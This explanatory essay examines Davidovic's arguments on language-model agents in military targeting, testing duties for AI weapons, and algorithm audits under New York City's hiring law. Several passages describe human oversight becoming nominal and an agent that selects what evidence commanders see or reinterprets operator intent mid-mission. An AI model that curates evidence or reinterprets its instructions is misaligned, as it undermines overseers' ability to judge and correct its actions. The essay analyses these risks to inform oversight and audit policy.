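No published reply to the preprint seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but Davidovic answers three objections herself. One is that people exercise judgment when they develop and test an agent, and governments already accept control exercised before deployment. She agrees that people need not decide at every step, but argues that an agent that keeps revising its sub-goals and drawing on new memories can produce results that neither the developer's nor the commander's intent explains. This reply is strongest for agents with broad freedom to replan. An agent that could choose only among a few approved plans would be closer to the Aegis warship system, whose commander sets its responses in advance.

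The second objection is that people could supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic replies that no person can follow so much processing in real time, so the supervisor would need another AI system to interpret the agents' work. The human would then judge whether the agents seem to perform well, rather than whether a building is a lawful target. Critics at a Washington hearing in September made a related point about speed (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

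Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College share this pessimism about supervision. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they predict that people who must approve too many fast decisions will bundle them, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission. They quote a user of Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His account also suggests that the number of decisions alone can make human approval meaningless, even without a language-model agent. Hill and Gerras conclude that armies will probably have to give machines more authority, whereas Davidovic wants better tests and technical limits.

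The third objection is that a human still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the murder weapon, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, not by the prosecutor's signature. An agent that selects the evidence for a strike is in the police officer's position.

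But human intelligence staff also select what commanders see. A commander who reads a two-page summary of a thousand reports depends on their choices, and few people would call that commander's judgment empty. Davidovic can answer that the staff's judgment is human too, so human judgment still explains the strike even if it isn't the commander's. This answer saves her conclusion but limits what the analogy can prove, because the police officer is also a person and the wrongful charge therefore has a human explanation. The analogy shows that whoever selects the evidence can matter more than whoever signs, but not that the signer's judgment counts for nothing.

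As a remedy, an army could require an agent to display every report that contradicts its identification of a target, just as courts can require the authorities to disclose evidence that favours the accused. The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to take precautions to verify their targets, and Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) examines how that duty applies when software helps with the decision. If an officer checks a recommendation against a live drone feed that the agent did not select, that check can be part of the explanation for a strike, and even more clearly for a refusal to strike. Such checks take time that commanders may prefer not to spend. Filler writes in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their own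 responsibility for judgment.

### Distance, and the case against a ban

Davidovic's reply about distant intentions seems compatible with her 2022 essay, even though the essay denied that an operator's distance from the final decision matters in itself. The essay's claim was about an operator who describes a class of targets using information as good as one would have about a single target. When an agent combines the data, the operator may not know what information it relied on, and the agent can reinterpret the operator's description during the mission.

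The 2026 argument is also conditional, holding that agents are unacceptable if justified fighting requires context-appropriate human judgment and control. Davidovic supports that condition mainly by pointing out that most policymakers and scholars accept it. Their agreement shows what governments have promised, but it doesn't show that morality requires human judgment and control. Someone who still holds the 2022 view could accept every step about authority and reject the condition. If tests showed that agents caused fewer civilian deaths than human analysts, that person would drop the requirement for human judgment and keep the agents.

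If the condition holds, a ban seems to follow, and in her summary Davidovic calls it the "logical implication" of her argument. In the paper she sets a ban aside as unrealistic because agents "are here to stay", and leaves open whether an ideal world would ban them. The paper cites a 2025 position paper by M. L. Cummings, who goes further and calls in its title for prohibiting generative AI in any form of weapon control.

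Recent events support Davidovic's prediction about what states will accept. The November conference in Geneva did not agree to negotiate binding rules, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting deadlines for the proposed command. Binding rules would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot see from the outside what software a weapon contains. But the claim that agents are already established depends on her weakest evidence. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, though those lasers offered less military advantage than faster targeting does. A government could keep agents out of target identification without waiting for a treaty.

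Davidovic recommends four steps instead of a ban:

- Governments should stop relying on human judgment as a central safeguard where it cannot be effective.
- Developers should create new tests for agents, including deliberate attempts to make them fail and trials with human teams in real conditions.
- Armed forces should require technical oversight, such as guardrails and parts of the control software that no language model interprets.
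- Policymakers should limit how far human judgment may be from the outcome, according to why they want it.

Rules that a language model doesn't interpret would address Davidovic's worry about initiative, since they could force the agent to stop and ask. But the four steps don't make agents acceptable by the paper's standard, because a thoroughly tested agent that selects the evidence still displaces human judgment. Testing can justify its use only if safety matters more than keeping that judgment, which is close to Davidovic's view in 2022.

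### Just preparation for war

She had already worked out much of the case for testing with Milton (Mitt) Regan of Georgetown Law. In *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan (2023) discuss *jus ante bellum*, the moral rules for what states do before a war, such as developing and testing weapons. They accept that a state may develop AI weapons to protect its people, but argue that it then has a duty to test them rigorously before deploying them and to avoid frightening other states into deploying theirs untested.

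The first duty concerns testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, the journal version of their argument, explains that verification checks whether a system meets its specifications, while validation checks whether those specifications serve the user's goals. A target recogniser could pass verification but fail validation if its designers specified the wrong task.

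AI makes both harder because it is often brittle, which means it fails outside the conditions it was trained for, sometimes without warning to the operator. An object recogniser may work in one climate and fail in another for reasons nobody anticipated. Davidovic and Regan therefore want testing to continue "cradle to grave", from development through use. They also want it to be modular, with rules for which changes to the software, data or setting require which tests, so that a small update does not restart the whole process.

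The tests should define an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which people can expect the weapon to perform as intended. Armed forces should then introduce the weapon gradually. Davidovic and Regan quote a comparison with medical residents, who take on riskier tasks without supervision only as they prove themselves. During this period, armed forces can run "shadow tests", in which the system records what it would do but cannot act. Testers need explanations that help them diagnose faults and find the limits of the envelope, while operators need to know how far to rely on a particular output. Davidovic and Regan also want testers to compare each system with the alternatives, including a human who does the same job.

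Davidovic and Regan's definition of AI weapons includes decision support, so these rules would cover a data-fusion agent. Dynamic memory, however, poses a problem for modular testing. Davidovic and Regan recognise that a model which updates itself in use may in effect become a new weapon. An agent's stored memories can change its behaviour in a similar way while the model stays the same, and a list of software changes would not show this. Testers would need a separate rule, for example that operators erase the memory between missions or that every long-running agent is retested at fixed intervals.

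The second duty addresses a security dilemma, in which one state's preparations lead others to feel less safe and arm themselves in response. Rivals cannot see what AI a weapon contains, so they may assume the worst and skip tests to keep up. Davidovic and Regan propose that states publish how they test without revealing results for particular weapons, agree on definitions, and let outsiders watch a system operate without seeing its code. States could also adopt an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Cold War rules for American and Soviet ships.

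They acknowledge that such measures often contain vague obligations and no means of verification, and that sharing safety methods may help an enemy build better weapons. They also ask governments not to describe AI as a source of decisive advantage. The American strategy of January 2026 is subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

### From principles to pass or fail

Davidovic proposed more specific legal requirements in *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, an essay on decision support that the Naval Academy's Stockdale Center reposted in 2025. She argues there that algorithms narrow an officer's options at every stage, from observing a scene to choosing an action. If software reports that a person is 60% likely to be a civilian, the officer needs to know why in order to reduce the danger to that person. A court may also need to know why, so that it can distinguish a mistaken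 identification from a wrongful decision about proportionality.

The table lists what an examiner could check under these proposals. The rows on operating limits and retesting come from Davidovic and Regan, and the other four come from the essay. The last column is an assessment of what the proposals leave undecided.

| Requirement | What an examiner could check | What someone must still decide |
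|---|---|---|
| Relative effectiveness | Results with and without AI on the same cases | How large an improvement justifies using it |
| Operating limits | Whether a mission stays within tested conditions | When a setting counts as new |
| Retesting | Whether a listed change led to the listed tests | Which changes belong on the list |
| Fairness | Whether false positives and false negatives are similar across protected groups | How to establish afterwards who was a civilian |
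| Explainability | Whether users can tell why the system gave an output | How good an explanation must be |
| Responsibility | Whether a named person answers for each decision that AI makes or assists | Whether that person knew enough to deserve blame |

The rows on retesting and responsibility come closest to a simple pass or fail, because an examiner could check them largely from records. Testing effectiveness requires a threshold and many trials. Suppose an army will accept at most one wrongful identification in a thousand. To be 95% confident that a system meets this limit, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, all in conditions that resemble those in which it will be used. A new environment could require thousands more.

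The proposals contain no such threshold. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues explain why one is hard to set. They combine the likelihood and severity of harm with how much risk a community will accept, and they want a forum of many interested groups to settle the limits. They concede that the relevant community is hard to define when the weapons cross borders. An armed force can set its own thresholds in the meantime, but then the organisation that wants the weapon also sets the standard it must meet.

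## Auditing algorithms: two frameworks Davidovic co-wrote and how audits have worked

Companies can hire an outside auditor to check their algorithms, so that they are not the only judges of their own work. Davidovic co-wrote two frameworks for such audits, both with colleagues from BABL AI, where she is chief ethics officer. BABL AI sells audits, so it stands to gain if governments require them. Davidovic and her two co-authors on the 2021 framework gave BABL AI Research as an affiliation but declared no potential conflict of interest. In the 2024 framework, she and her five co-authors disclosed that they all worked for a for-profit business that had used the framework since 2022 and would benefit if audits became widespread.

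### Scoring an essay grader

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, define an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests, which also identifies what causes that impact. The auditor works in this order:

1. Settle the purpose. A regulator may want to check legal compliance, a vendor or buyer may want to reduce risks, and a member of the public may want a general ethical assessment.
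2. Describe the context, including who uses the algorithm, what they do with its output and whether a person intervenes.
3. List everyone the algorithm could affect and the interests it might threaten.
4. Score the algorithm on 13 metrics, which cover bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access.
5. Fill in a relevancy matrix, which rates how much poor performance on each metric would threaten each interest.
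6. Look for metrics with a poor score and high relevance.

Auditors examine context early because the same software can do different amounts of harm depending on who uses it. A loan-risk score may be statistically biased, but the harm also depends on how a loan officer uses it.

The paper illustrates the matrix with a fictitious AI that grades student essays. It considers two student interests, privacy and non-discrimination, and two metrics. Societal bias is a systematic advantage or disadvantage for some group that reflects a bias in society. Transparency of data use and collection measures how well people know what happens to their data. The relevance ratings below are from the paper, but the scores are invented to show how the matrix produces a result.

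| Metric | Invented score | Relevance to privacy | Relevance to non-discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal bias | Poor | Low | High |
| Transparency of data use and collection | Poor | High | Medium |

Societal bias is highly relevant to non-discrimination but has low relevance to privacy, since a grader can mark poorer students unfairly without exposing anyone's data. Transparency is highly relevant to privacy because students cannot consent to uses of their essays that they don't know about. Its relevance to non-discrimination is medium and arises because the vendor might use the essays to update the grader, which could compound an existing bias.

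Suppose tests show that the grader gives lower marks to equally good essays from poorer students. The auditor flags a risk of discrimination, because the grader scores poorly on societal bias, which is highly relevant to non-discrimination. That score is no reason to flag privacy, but the auditor also flags privacy if the school doesn't tell students that the vendor keeps their essays. The two problems need different remedies, because telling students about the data would not make their marks fairer.

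The framework doesn't specify how biased a grader must be to earn a poor score. Brown and colleagues allow written assessments, numbers or categories, but say all three need standardized rubrics and that "much more work" remains on this part. Until somebody writes the rubrics, two competent auditors could test the same grader and disagree about whether to flag it. The paper also leaves open who should perform audits and how regulators should organise them.

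Some harms do not fit this scoring method neatly. One of the 13 metrics, infringement of legal rights, covers cases in which merely using an algorithm violates someone's rights, and the examples include "some autonomous weapons". If using a weapon is wrong in itself, a high score for accuracy doesn't make it acceptable. The paper does not specify which weapons, but the remark is consistent with Davidovic's 2022 suggestion that there may be cases in which armies should not use AI.

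### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) take financial auditing as their model. They define a criterion audit as an independent external evaluation, based on set criteria, of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework" such as a law or standard. The system must satisfy every criterion, and the auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each from evidence available during the audit. To be independent, the auditor must have no contract with the audited organisation or, if that organisation pays for the audit, work under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

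The audit must meet four conditions:

- Its criteria are standardized and public.
- Its aim is to measure compliance with a law or other normative framework, or to give assurance of it.
- The auditors have standardized training and accreditation, and follow professional standards of quality and ethics.
- The public can see the results, at least in restricted form.

An auditor can test the system directly or verify tests the company has run. Direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, but Lam and colleagues build their procedure on verification, partly because it is cheaper when a company has many algorithms and its own internal audit team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them impartially. This argument is reasonable, but verification makes the auditor depend on documents from the company, which has an interest in passing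 the audit.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor scopes the system through questionnaires or interviews.
2. The company submits documents, and the auditor forms a first opinion on each criterion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching the company's staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that shows whether the system met each criterion, the final outcome and the auditor's formal opinion.
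5. The system receives a certification that states the outcome.

The 2021 framework produced an open-ended ethical assessment, while the 2024 framework produces a pass or fail against a particular law or standard. Lam and colleagues list the 2021 paper among qualitative assessments of risks or impacts, which they distinguish from audits because an audit needs a definite outcome. Regulators and customers can act more easily on a definite outcome, but it covers only what the law or standard covers. The essay grader could pass an audit under a law about racial and sex bias without the auditor examining what the vendor does with the students' essays.

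### New York City's hiring law

Lam and colleagues apply the criterion audit to New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and that a tool advances 60 of the men and 39 of the women:

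- The men's selection rate is 60/200, or 30%.
- The women's selection rate is 39/150, or 26%.
- The women's impact ratio is 26/30, or about 0.87.

American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a guideline, not the legal definition of discrimination. If the tool had advanced only 33 women, their ratio would have been about 0.73. Local Law 144 would still have allowed the employer to use the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

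Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for these audits, in three categories. Eight concern the analysis of disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes between groups. The company must define the tool, the data and what counts as a positive outcome, and must disclose the impact ratios. Three criteria on governance require the company to make a person or body accountable for the risk of bias and to show that they do the job. Three on risk assessment require the company to have identified and evaluated the relevant risks.

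The law explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues include the other two groups because they think an auditor cannot otherwise tell whether that analysis is reliable. For instance, recruiters may mostly contact the candidates on the first page of a ranked list. If the company notes this in its risk assessment, the auditor can check whether the impact ratios take page position into account.

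A pass under the 14 main criteria means that the company has properly analysed and disclosed the rates at which a tool selects men and women, and members of different races, and that it has people and procedures to deal with bias. A tool can pass without selecting these groups at similar rates, because none of the criteria sets a minimum impact ratio.

### How the law has worked

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the law about four months after it took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

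The other employers may not have broken the law, because city rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. Of the 26 firms that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This loophole resembles the problem Davidovic sees in military policy, since an employer can avoid the audit by saying that a person's judgment counts for more than the software's.

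The audits that employers did publish looked favourable. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because a low ratio could help someone sue them under other discrimination laws. City fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and a lawsuit can cost far more.

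A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected 116 audits from 44 reports that had appeared by early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier, lower count because one audit can contain many ratios. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

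Missing data make even the favourable ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In the invented example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 39/200 and their impact ratio 0.65. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.48. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

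An audit may also contain little information about the employer that publishes it. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants.

The New York State Comptroller has also criticised the city's enforcement of the law, calling it "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) reproduces the Comptroller's figures for 32 companies, among which the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The city agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the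 Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Enforcement may improve. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, though they write for a firm that sells these audits. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told companies in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general.

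### Easy passes and audit-washing

Lam and colleagues expected some of these problems. They worry about opinion shopping, in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve them. Little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and an auditing firm with stricter rules on independence may lose customers. No set of audit standards has been widely adopted, and companies may try to shape the standards in their own interest. Auditors learn mostly on the job, even though many criteria require difficult judgments.

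The legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn of "audit washing", in which an audit distracts from the harms it was supposed to prevent, or excuses them. Lam and colleagues accept that weak rules on independence could encourage this. Gerchick and colleagues give examples of overconfident claims, including one vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias. The public version of that audit did not even give the number of applicants in each group.

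One of their examples involves BABL AI, which produced 16% of the reports in their sample. They write that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and that they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. They don't name the auditor there, but the two reports they cite are BABL AI's audits of a matching model from the company Eightfold. Companies may fix faults during an audit or decide not to publish a failure, so the lack of published failures does not prove that BABL AI is lenient. But the public cannot tell which explanation is right, and a reader may easily take "passed" to mean "unbiased".

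Local Law 144 is not a full test of the criterion audit, since it requires neither accredited auditors nor a standard set of criteria. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A stricter law could correct this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating a public repository of audits and requiring employers to register an audit before using a tool, which would make a missing audit much harder to hide.

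### Could a secret weapons programme pass?

Neither framework sets out an audit for weapons, but the four conditions of a criterion audit can be applied to a secret programme. The easiest to meet is probably a legal framework to audit against, because Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review whether new weapons would be lawful. Governments carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish them. An outside auditor could check records of responsibility and retesting, but proportionality would be much harder to audit because it has no agreed scale.

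A defence ministry could publish many of its criteria without revealing results, much as Davidovic and Regan propose for test methods. It would have to keep some details secret, such as the list of decoys that a weapon must recognise, because an enemy who saw the list would know which decoys not to use.

Accredited auditors could obtain security clearances, but their independence would be harder to protect, because the ministry that wants the weapon would normally choose and pay the auditor, and few firms would have enough cleared staff to compete. A parliament could prevent the ministry from shopping for a favourable opinion by appointing the auditor itself. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office already examines classified programmes for Congress.

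Publishing the results is the hardest condition to meet. Lam and colleagues allow disclosure to be restricted for security reasons, but even their minimum report shows whether the system met each criterion. An enemy would learn little from a pass but could learn of a weakness to exploit from a failure. The ministry would therefore want to publish only passes, and outsiders could not tell a hidden failure from an audit that never happened. A parliamentary committee with access to the full report could hold the ministry to account, though this would not count as public disclosure.

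New York's experience also suggests that the ministry should not decide which systems need an audit. The ministry could claim that a program that ranks buildings only assists an officer, just as employers claim that recruiters make the real decisions. An outside inspectorate could keep a classified register and require an audit of every targeting tool before use, regardless of how much officers say they rely on it. The inspectorate would still lack data, because armies often do not know which of the people they killed were civilians.

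A secret programme could use the 2021 framework more easily, since it does not require publication. Its staff could list civilians near a target among the people affected and rate accuracy as highly relevant to the civilians' survival. But those civilians would have no way to challenge the ratings, and the staff would have to write their own rubric for sufficient accuracy.
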